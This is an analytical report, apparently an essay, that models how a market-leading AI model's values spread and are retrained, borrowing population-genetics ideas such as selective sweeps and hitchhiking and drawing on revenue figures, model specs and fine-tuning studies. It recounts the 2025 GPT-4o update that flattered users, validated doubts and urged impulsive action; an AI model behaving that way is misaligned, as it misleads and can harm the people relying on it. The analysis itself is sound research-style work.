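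General capability does not seem to explain why Anthropic gained on OpenAI in the first half of 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scores 157.9, against 155.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. GPT-5.5 Pro followed in April with 161.3, and Claude Fable 5 in June with 161.0. The margins of error overlap, but OpenAI's best released models were at least level with Anthropic's while Anthropic was growing much faster.

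A more specific capability, writing code, may have mattered more. According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal attributed Anthropic's lead in sales partly to its popular programming tool. Such a tool's success depends on both the model's ability to write code and the software around it, and revenue figures alone can't separate the two.

Measuring the effect of capability more cleanly would require the same customers to choose between models that differ in capability but have the same price, interface and availability. Without such a measurement, 0.13 a month is a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's total advantage over ten months, but the part due to capability could be much smaller, or larger if Anthropic was short of capacity.

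### Sweep time and time in the lead

The model assumes that the advantage lasts until the favoured variant has taken over. The next table shows how many months a sweep would take at three values of s. Two are the ten-month and seven-month estimates from revenue, and the third is roughly the rate of the most successful models on OpenRouter. One column starts from 1% of the market, and the other from Anthropic's 31% share of the two companies' revenue.

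| s per month | Months from 1% to 50% | Months from 31% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 35 | 23 |
| 0.18 | 26 | 17 |
| 0.42 | 11 | 7 |

No recent model has led in capability for that long. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed again since then. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in November 2026.

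At an s of 0.18 a month, a model that starts with 1% of the market reaches 1.3% in seven weeks (about 1.6 months), and one that starts with 30% reaches 36%. A model would need an s of about 2.9 a month to go from 1% to half the market in that time. Use can jump that fast just after a release, but in the cases Fradkin studied the jump ended within weeks.

Something similar happens in bacteria and other organisms with little recombination. Before a favoured mutation has spread through the population, a better one in another cell line may overtake it. Geneticists call this clonal interference.

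Losing first place on a benchmark index doesn't immediately end a model's commercial advantage. The new leader's margin may be too small for customers to notice, and habit may keep them from switching. Even so, the most used model on OpenRouter typically keeps first place for only a few months, much less time than a sweep would take at the rates estimated from revenue.

If s varies from month to month, the change in the logarithm of the odds equals the sum of the monthly values. A developer whose s is 0.18 in half of all months and −0.18 in the other half ends with the same odds it started with. A complete sweep requires a developer to be ahead often enough, or by enough, to keep its average s positive for years.

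A developer could achieve this with a series of models, even if none of them leads for long. During its rise in the first half of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 as well as Fable 5, so the revenue estimates measure the growth of a family of models. A value trait can spread with the family only if the developer passes it on from each model to the next.

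## How often are a model's values changed after release?

Revenue figures gave a fairly direct estimate of s. The evidence on the retraining rate, v, is patchier and comes from companies' announcements, their published rules and training experiments.

Three groups can change a model's values after release. Its developer can update it or replace it with a successor. Deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can add instructions or fine-tune it. If the weights are open, others can make derivatives. If these groups act independently, v is the sum of the rates at which each replaces the value across the model's total use.

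### Updates by the developer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please, and withdrew it within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

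OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter people. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its automated tests did not measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

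Accidental changes like this one also count towards v. The breakdown v = c × w × d counts only deliberate changes, so it underestimates the rate when developers also change values by mistake. But the April episode adds very little to v over a longer period, because F = exp(−vt) assumes that replaced values never return, and OpenAI restored the old behaviour after about five days. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

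Other updates lasted. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, together with later entries reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, list six lasting changes to how a model already in ChatGPT responds between mid-May 2025 and mid-November 2026, an average of one every three months. Four of them concerned tone, pacing and phrasing, all between January and May 2026, and for one of these OpenAI changed only the system prompt. The other two were more closely related to values. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental distress and to calm the conversation. In October 2026, it made GPT-6 less flattering for some users. This report counts flattery as a value trait because a flattering model endorses whatever its user already thinks.

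Flattery and responses to distress each had one lasting change in 18 months, a rate of about 0.06 changes a month. These rates are calculated from announcement dates and are very uncertain. If changes happen at random times, one change in 18 months is compatible with any rate from about 0.001 to 0.3 a month.

None of the six announcements mentions new answers to a political or moral question. The answers may still have changed, because announcements can be incomplete. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised afterwards to announce even subtle changes. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

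An update may also affect only some of a model's users. The October 2026 change applied to people who used ChatGPT for free, on the Go plan or without signing in, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the main GPT-6 model unchanged. The change reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users, because so few of them pay. It probably affected a smaller share of requests, if subscribers use ChatGPT more heavily than other users.

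Other companies send their requests through a separate interface, the API, where old models can last longer. OpenAI left the API unchanged when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and again when it retired GPT-5.5 in October. A value can therefore persist in other companies' products after it has gone from ChatGPT.

### From one model to the next

Developers also replace whole models. Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI replaced the everyday model in ChatGPT five times, about once every three months, going from GPT-5 through versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 to GPT-6. Users can be switched to a new model without choosing it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on its successors.

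The effect on v depends on how often a successor keeps a given value. Let q be the probability that it does. After n replacements, the chance that the value has survived is qⁿ. With one replacement every three months, this is equivalent to a constant rate of

v = −ln(q)/3 per month.

If q is 99%, v is about 0.003, rising to 0.035 if q is 90% and 0.23 if q is 50%. Release dates alone therefore leave v uncertain by a factor of about 70, and how successors acquire their values matters much more than how often they appear.

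A successor model could inherit values through its weights, its training data or a written specification. Weights seem to be the least important for OpenAI's chat models. OpenAI says it post-trains a base model afresh for each major update, first on ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning. By this account, it has to teach much of the assistant's behaviour again each time, although the base model may already favour some behaviours.

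Training data can carry values from one model to the next. Some of the ideal responses in OpenAI's training data come from existing models, and Anthropic also trains new models on text written by earlier ones. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the document that sets out its intended values to write several kinds of training data. If a model's answers lean one way, the examples it writes for its successor are likely to lean the same way, even if no one at the company has noticed.

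A written specification preserves the values a developer has deliberately chosen. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that the text was not in the system prompt, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used it in training. Anthropic published the full text as Claude's constitution in January 2026. The constitution covers Claude's mainline, general-purpose models, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's specialised models have the same values.

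SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it 32 months later. OpenAI revises its equivalent, the Model Spec, more often. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision nine months later. Five more revisions followed, in September, October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026. The average interval is about five months, with gaps ranging from six weeks to nine months.

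Most revisions affect few values. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania and added a section on supporting users' ties to other people. In December, it added principles for teenagers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people that led to some of the September changes. The respondents largely agreed with the existing Spec, and OpenAI made changes where they disagreed with it.

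Even the largest reorganisation seems to have changed less than its announcement might suggest. OpenAI arranged its guidance around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI left its absolute prohibitions, or red lines, unchanged. It dropped separate sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI treated these as guidance on style, but thezvi considered them more important than that.

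A model's behaviour can also change before or after the published text is revised. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the October text. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had learned Anthropic's new constitution before the company published it. Counting revisions therefore roughly shows how often developers reconsider their models' intended values, but not how often the models' values change in use.

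### Instructions and fine-tuning by deployers

OpenAI decides how much of a model's behaviour deployers can change with instructions. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the model should follow the Spec itself and then applicable instructions from OpenAI, deployers (which it calls developers) and users. Since September 2025, the highest level, root, has contained rules that no instruction in a conversation can override. Users can explicitly override rules at the user level, and can override guidelines, the level below, just by implying a different preference.

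The share of use whose controllers can change a value, c, is close to zero for a root-level rule if the model follows the Spec and we count only changes made through instructions. For a guideline, c could be close to 100%. A revision can change c without changing the default behaviour. For example, thezvi notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level in October 2026. The rule is that a model should avoid unintended consequences when it acts on someone's behalf. A user could now tell the model to ignore it, although Claude's assessment, which thezvi asked for, was that this made no practical difference.

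Many common instructions change only tone or task. ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. These settings might affect how often the model agrees with people, but that isn't their stated purpose. A bank may tell a model to discuss only the bank's accounts and loans. The model will then decline to discuss immigration, but the instruction hasn't changed the views it would otherwise express.

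Requests where the value question can't arise are best left out when estimating F, the share of use that still has the original value. Suppose the question could arise in 10% of a model's use, and deployers' instructions replace the original answer in 10% of those cases. F for that value is then 0.9, even though the replacement affects only 1% of all requests. Dividing these changes by all use would understate v, while counting every system prompt as a change of values would greatly exaggerate it.

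Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because training a model for one task can change its answers to unrelated questions. It can, for example, weaken the model's safety behaviour. A deployer who only wanted a better customer-service agent may change the model's values without knowing it.

OpenAI's announcements describe these options but don't give the number of people who use them. That number alone would not be enough to calculate v. A useful study would take a representative sample of deployers' instructions and fine-tuned models, ask each version and its original the same contested questions, and weight the differences in their answers by how much each version is used. Repeating the study every few months would show whether v stays constant.

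### Derivatives of open models

Open-weight derivatives leave a better public record. The largest study of them, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models. It reconstructs family trees from the parent models that publishers name. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Five of Granite's 18 direct derivatives are fine-tunes, and the other 13 are quantizations, which are copies compressed to run on less powerful computers. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own.

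Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, the labels that record details such as a model's licence, languages and task. They scored the overlap between any two models' labels from 0 to 1, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings, or fine-tunes of the same parent, were on average more like each other than like the parent. Comparisons of model cards, the documents that describe each model, gave broadly similar results.

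Laufer and colleagues measured what publishers write about their models, not the models' values. Two fine-tunes with identical labels could give opposite answers about abortion, and a new licence doesn't change a model's output.

The resemblance between siblings is still evidence of how derivatives change. If changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would drift from the parent separately. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction. A small calculation, not in their paper, shows how fast. Suppose each child changes a given label with probability m, always to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match with probability (1 − m)² + m². Siblings are more alike than parent and child only if m is greater than one half.

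The changes that Laufer and colleagues counted are rarer than this. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 cases, and tasks differed in 23%. If these rates were the same in every family, siblings would match less often than parent and child on both labels. The overall result must therefore come from other labels that most fine-tunes change, or from families in which nearly every child makes the same change. One candidate is the label naming the parent model, which siblings share and the parent lacks. Another is automatically generated documentation, since about 30% of derivatives have model cards that mention it.

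Licences are the closest of these labels to a value trait, because some restrict how people may use a model. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids sexual chatbots. When derivatives of Gemma have a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restriction. Across all licences, 84% of changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive. Some of these changes may break the original terms. At least for licences, many makers of derivatives do not treat the original developer's wishes as binding.

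If makers of derivatives changed values in the same way, retraining would reduce the founder's share but restore little variety, because most users who no longer encountered the original value would encounter the same replacement. Values could follow the same pattern as language support. Base models often support many languages, but their derivatives overwhelmingly drift towards English alone.

The 15% and 23% are rates per derivative, whereas v is a rate per month of use. To convert between them, we need to know the share of a model's use that moves to new derivatives each month. If that share were 2%, and 15% of derivatives changed a given value, v would be 0.003. Both numbers are hypothetical when applied to values. Derivatives also differ greatly in popularity, so one widely used fine-tune could matter more than thousands of unused ones. Researchers could test for changes in values directly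 by asking parent models and their derivatives the same questions, as they can with DeepSeek's political answers.

### How firmly training sets a value

Values that are easy to change through training aren't necessarily changed often, but they are more likely to change by accident. If values survive most further training, v should be close to the rate of deliberate changes. Otherwise, ordinary updates could erode them too.

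In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values through the two usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. The team trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3.

The researchers measured values with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. Averaging the estimates for all answers on a topic gives three stance probabilities that add up to 1. Drift is the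 change in one of these probabilities between the start and end of a training stage.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the stances the models expressed. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples for teaching a model to follow instructions, raised the supportive share by 0.15 and left the neutral share almost unchanged. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, so the models moved towards the stances in their data.

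Most developers use such data to make a model more helpful, not to give it opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found no loss of general ability after fine-tuning. Different examples can therefore give the same base model different values without reducing its general abilities, so values and capability can be separated, as recombination can separate two loci on a chromosome.

Preference training usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular sets of paired answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three training methods. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point. DPO learns directly from the pairs, with the starting model as a reference. SimPO uses no reference model and stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one is ahead by a fixed margin. The next table gives the largest drift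 each method produced with UltraFeedback on abortion, immigration or climate change.

| Training | Data | Topic | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | WildChat | Immigration | Neutral +0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Alpaca | Immigration | Support +0.15 |
| PPO | UltraFeedback | Climate change | Support +0.20 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | Abortion | Neutral −0.13 |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback | Climate change | Support +0.27 |
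| PPO | Contrasting pairs, support preferred | Immigration | Support 0.00 |
| DPO | Contrasting pairs, support preferred | Immigration | Support +0.53 |
| SimPO | Contrasting pairs, support preferred | Immigration | Support +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning establishes a model's values and that preference training rarely realigns them. They describe the drifts from ordinary preference data as minimal, which seems to understate the largest ones. A drift of 0.27 means that at least 27 answers in 100 took a different stance, and it exceeds the 0.15 that supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca produced. The direction of drift also varied by method. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO replaced neutral answers mainly with supportive ones, while DPO replaced them mainly with opposed ones.

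The table's last three rows use contrasting pairs to test why the effect is usually small. In the popular datasets, the two answers in a pair mostly differ in length, tone or style, and seldom in stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answer as preferred, DPO moved support for immigration by 0.53, the largest shift in the table. When they marked the opposing answer as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main stance. PPO hardly moved the model in either case, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its penalty for departing from the starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger drifts.

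A value that the training data supports is thus easier to strengthen than to reverse, and one that the data never addresses may survive preference training largely by default. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

These experiments do not show that values are hard to change in general. They tested preference training after supervised fine-tuning, but a deployer who adapts a finished model often uses more supervised fine-tuning, which moved stances within a tenth of a training run. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and updated all the weights on large datasets. A deployer who fine-tunes a finished model on a few hundred examples might change its stances much less. The largest models tested have 8 billion weights, which is small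 compared with leading commercial models.

The WildChat results also suggest that values can pass from one model to another through distillation. The example answers came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues think the trained models probably became more neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers or refuse. If so, a disposition passed from an OpenAI model to models from Meta and Alibaba without anyone copying weights. The evidence is indirect, because WildChat and Alpaca differ in both their questions and the source of their answers. A better test would use the same questions with answers from two teacher models that have different values.

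Distillation can preserve a value in two ways. A developer that trains a successor on its old model's answers raises q, the chance that the successor keeps the value. A rival that trains on those answers takes the value into its own share of the market, so the leader's values could spread even among people who never use its model. Similarly, in the 1974 model, recombination moves the founder's neutral allele onto b chromosomes.

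### What is known about each trait

The table orders value traits by the strength of the evidence on how often they change. The rates are calculated from the dates of announcements and revisions. They all describe developers, and only the first two refer to changes in a model's behaviour.

| Value trait | Who makes the change | Evidence | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Developer | OpenAI made one lasting change in 18 months, and had withdrawn another just before | About 0.06 |
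| Response to users in distress | Developer | OpenAI made one lasting change in 18 months | About 0.06 |
| Any rule in a published specification | Developer | OpenAI made six revisions in 30 months, and Anthropic one full replacement in 32 | 0.2 at OpenAI and 0.03 at Anthropic for a revision of any kind, and lower for a given rule |
| OpenAI's red lines | Developer | thezvi found no change in the October 2026 revision | Unknown; a single comparison is too little for a rate |
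| Stances on abortion, immigration and climate change | Anyone who retrains the model | Bhatia and colleagues measured how far training moves them, but not how often people retrain them | Unknown |
| Values of open-weight derivatives | Makers of derivatives | Laufer and colleagues measured changes in metadata only | Unknown |
| Values that deployers' instructions override | Deployers | OpenAI states which rules instructions can override, but not how often they do | Unknown |

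## How far would a winning model carry its values?

A neutral value that nobody changes spreads exactly as far as the model that has it. How far any other neutral value spreads depends on how often people change it relative to s, and on the model's market share when its growth begins. The table gives the retained share, h, for four ratios and two starting shares. The starting shares are 5%, which a new model from an established developer might have, and one in a million, which is typical of a new mutation in a large population.

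| r/s | h from a starting share of 5% | h from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.00001 |

No source publishes these figures or the other predictions below. They follow from the formulas already derived, together with the assumptions stated beside them.

### The effect of a large starting share

The starting share makes little difference at a ratio of 0.01. At 0.1, the model that starts at 5% retains three times as much as the mutation, and at 0.5 it retains about 200 times as much.

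The difference comes from how long each stays rare. With s at 0.18 a month, a model needs 16 months to grow from 5% to half the market, but 77 months to get there from one in a million. During the extra five years, nearly all use belongs to rivals with other values, so recombination has its full effect. The mutation would need a ratio of about 0.02 to retain as much as the model that starts at 5% with a ratio of 0.1.

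In Barton's example of the same trade-off, with s = 0.1, he predicts the same average loss of variation in a population of a million with r = 0.01 as in a population of a million million with r = 0.0045. Squaring the population size doubles the logarithm of the starting share, so r has to fall by slightly more than half to keep the loss the same.

A large starting share also raises the minimum value of h. Even if recombination were so frequent that linkage made no difference, the model's original 5% of use would still contribute its value to the final mix, so h can't fall below 0.05. For a model that starts with 31% of the market, the minimum is 0.31. Some of the high retained share in such cases is therefore just the model's starting share.

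In genetics, a favoured allele with many initial carriers removes less variation as it spreads, because those carriers generally have different genes around it. Ohta and Kimura raised this point against the 1974 model, and *SANTA-SIM*, a paper on software that simulates the evolution of viruses, also makes it. Copies of an AI model, however, are identical when the developer releases them, so even if the model has 5% of the market on its first day, all of those copies start with the same values.

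The starting share can be much larger than 5%. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people rely on Instant every day. Most of them had not compared it with its rivals that week, and the new model's values reached them because OpenAI switched them over. The hitchhiking calculation applies only to the growth that followed.

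### Retraining during and after the sweep

The figures for h assume that changes to a value become less effective as rivals disappear, as recombination does. Retraining doesn't depend on rivals. Suppose v is a tenth of s and the model grows from 5% to 95% of all use. If new users choose between the original and retrained versions in proportion to their current use, the share of the model's use that still has the original value is

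F = (0.0526/19)^0.1 = 0.55,

where 0.0526 and 19 are the odds at the start and end. This compares with 0.75 under recombination. If every new user instead gets the original version from the developer, F is 0.74 at the same point.

The sweep from 5% to 95% takes 33 months when s is 0.18. With v at 0.018, the original value continues to decline after the sweep. In the proportional case, F is 0.34 five years after release and 0.12 after ten. Any estimate of how far a model carries its values therefore has to include a date as well as a market share.

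### From chromosome distance to a ranking of traits

*Population Genomic Scans for Natural Selection and Demography* describes how hitchhiking weakens with distance along a chromosome. Values in a model's weights have no comparable distance between them, since every copy contains all of them. The counterpart of distance is v/s, the rate at which people change a trait after release divided by the strength of selection. A trait that people seldom change acts like a gene close to the favoured locus, and one that they change every few months acts like a gene far away.

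The comparison with distance along a chromosome is limited because retraining can change a model's traits in any order. When a chromosome breaks between the favoured locus and a near neighbour, everything beyond that neighbour on the same side is separated from the favoured locus too, so a distant allele can't easily remain if a closer one has left. A developer, however, can change a model's answers on abortion without changing its tone, or the reverse. The ranking of traits shows only how fast each one changes, and it can differ between developers.

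With s at 0.18 and a starting share of 5%, if a value changes at a rate of about 0.021 a month, or once every four years, half of the winner's use will have lost the original value by the time the winner reaches 95% of the market. Values mostly survive the sweep only if they change less often than this.

### Tone, political stances and readiness to defer

Three traits illustrate the range. Their rates are assumptions, some with more evidence than others, and all three calculations treat the trait as neutral.

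OpenAI often changes the tone of its models. When it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in about March 2026, it wanted ChatGPT to be less "cringe" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5.5 Instant brought shorter answers and fewer emojis in early May. Later that month, an update cut down on overlong answers and bullet points, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes another update, on 24 June, that made the model more conversational. In early August, OpenAI gave paying subscribers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with more direct answers and more compact formatting, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI скасовує ліміти на безплатні текстові чати з ChatGPT*.

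That is about one change a month, counting both new models and updates. The June and August updates are in addition to the four changes of tone counted earlier from OpenAI's release notes. But most changes affect only some features of tone. For example, a model can become more concise without becoming less warm. The calculation assumes that one change in five replaces a given feature, such as heavy use of emojis, so v is 0.2 a month.

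For stances on contested political questions, the evidence conflicts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings over periods of up to 25 days. After 25 days, ratings from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus had changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Same-day differences between these models and the others were larger, at 0.67 to 0.88 points. Part of the drift arose because the researchers changed the order of the questions each day. Ratings from Mistral's chatbot moved by as much as 1.0 point, which the paper attributes to a change of system. Ordinary drift over a month is thus too small to count as a new stance, but replacing the system can change ratings more than switching to another company's chatbot.

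*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found a clear change in xAI's Grok between February and July 2026. In February, Grok 3 adapted its stance on abortion to the politics a user professed. In July, Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but not for liberals. The paper notes that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and that scoring refusals as neutral answers makes the change disappear from the average.

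Developers may differ in how stable their models' political behaviour is. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on whether they respond to opposed political requests with the same sentiment and helpfulness. OpenAI's score fell from 65% for GPT-5 to 43% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.1, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 44%, 48% and 52%. A rate estimated from one company's models may be wrong for another's.

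One change in the five months between the two Grok tests would imply a v of 0.2 a month. OpenAI announced no change to a political stance in 18 months. Pooling the two gives one change in 23 months, or about 0.04 a month. This may be too high, because Grok's case drew attention because its stance changed. The calculation uses 0.03, but much higher or lower rates would also fit the evidence.

Readiness to defer means how readily a model lets people correct or stop it, even if its own reasoning supports a different action. No dated record shows how this trait has changed, so its rate of change is purely an assumption. The calculation uses 0.003 a month, the rate found earlier for a value that each successor model, released every three months, has a 99% chance of keeping. Buyers and deployers rarely have occasion to notice or alter the trait, which is a reason to expect a low rate. But new training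 methods could change it by accident, which would make the true rate higher.

The next table uses these rates with s = 0.18 and a starting share of 5%. The two columns for F are for month 33, when the model reaches 95% of the market.

| Trait | Assumed v per month | v/s | h, if changes act like recombination | F, new use in proportion | F, new users get the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
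| Political stance | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Readiness to defer | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The winning model would keep almost none of its original tone through the sweep, but nearly all of its readiness to defer. The method of calculation makes little practical difference for these two traits. It matters a good deal for political stances, because the original stance survives in over a third of the model's use under one assumption and in three-fifths under another.

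Developers probably revise the values that users can easily see, such as tone, more than any others. If so, the values that spread furthest with a winning model will tend to be those that people discuss least. This is a guess, and nobody has measured how visibility and v are related.

### Diversity falls, but the average does not move

Suppose a value trait has two versions and rivals' use is split evenly between them. Heterozygosity (H), the probability that two randomly drawn requests go to models with different versions, is then 0.50. The table shows H after the sweep. The last two columns are again for a 95% market share. The middle column assumes proportional growth, and that the people who retrain the model act independently and choose between the two versions as evenly as rivals did.

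| Trait | H after a complete sweep, recombination | H at 95%, independent retraining | H at 95%, one developer changes every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Political stance | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Readiness to defer | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The market's loss of diversity depends on the square of the share of the winner's use that keeps the original value. For political stances, that share is 63% under recombination, and the market loses about 40% of its diversity. Under independent retraining, the share is 37% and the loss is an eighth. For readiness to defer, the market loses about 90% of its diversity under recombination and 74% under independent retraining.

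As in genetics, the sweep favours neither version on average. Suppose 30% of rivals' use would answer yes to some political question and 70% no. If the winner's capability has nothing to do with its answer, the chance that the winner answers yes is also 30%. With h at 0.63, yes rises to 74% of the market if the winner says yes, and falls to 11% if it says no. The average over the two outcomes is

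0.3 × 74% + 0.7 × 11% = 30%.

But neither outcome is close to 30%. Someone who knew only the expected frequency of yes would predict no change, even though the sweep was certain to cause a large one.

Gillespie (2000), in *Genetic drift in an infinite population. The pseudohitchhiking model*, studied how repeated sweeps affect a nearby neutral locus. Allele frequencies at the locus change at random, much as under genetic drift, even in an infinitely large population, where ordinary drift is absent. But the changes come in rapid jumps, so the standard mathematics of drift, which assumes many small steps, does not apply.

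The jumps can be very large in a market. One sweep with h = 0.63 causes as much random variation as drawing two or three requests at random and giving the whole market their mix of answers. A market with millions of customers would hardly drift if each chose a value separately, but it can swing from one prevailing answer to another when a new model wins, because the customers get their values from a single source.

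Retraining can push the average in one direction if the people retraining models want the same change. If everyone who changes a model's stance on immigration makes it more supportive, support will rise regardless of which model wins. Their preferences then cause the rise, and the sweep only determines the value they start from.

### When one developer changes every copy

F is a share of use when thousands of deployers each make their own changes, but when one developer changes every copy at once, F is the probability that the change has not yet happened.

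For political stances, v = 0.03 gives an F of 0.37 after 33 months. With many independent deployers, about 37% of the model's use would have the original stance. If only the developer makes changes, there is a 37% chance that all of the model's use has the original stance and a 63% chance that none of it does. The expected share is the same in both cases, but in the second the actual share can't be 37%.

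When one developer updates a model, its users receive the change at almost the same time. Android Authority reports that OpenAI's June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant reached paying users first and free users within a day. That delay is negligible in a sweep lasting nearly three years. By September, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

The record of such changes can also be lost. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that researchers can no longer query Grok 3. If nobody tested a value before the developer changed it, there may be no way to learn what it was. Asking the same questions regularly can at least show when an answer changed.

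*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found such step changes during the campaign, with some models' answers shifting abruptly and staying shifted. It looked at six models without internet access, which rules out new information from the web as the cause. On 3 September 2024, several Claude and GPT models changed together, especially on questions about predictions and exit polls, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The paper could not match the step to known model updates. Whatever the cause, a step shared by competing companies' models is a reason not to assume that developers' changes are independent.

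Changing every copy of the model at once restores no diversity, because all the copies move to the same new value. The last column of the previous table therefore has the same low figure for all three traits. Tone may change a dozen times during the sweep, but at any moment nearly all of the winner's users have the same default. The remaining 0.05 comes from rivals' 5% of the market.

Real cases often lie between the two extremes. In December 2025, OpenAI added personal settings for warmth and emojis to ChatGPT (Ratnam, 2025, *New ChatGPT Personality Settings Allow Users to Adjust Warmth*). These restore some variety in tone, even though OpenAI sets the default for everyone. Developers also give different groups different models, so a value can change for one group and persist in another. In August 2026, OpenAI moved users on the Free and Go plans to GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while Plus and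 Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol.

It doesn't take many independent sources to restore diversity. Suppose 37% of a model's use has the original stance, and n equally popular retrained versions share the rest, each with a stance drawn at random from the old range. The proportion of the old diversity that exists within the model's use is

1 − F² − (1 − F)²/n.

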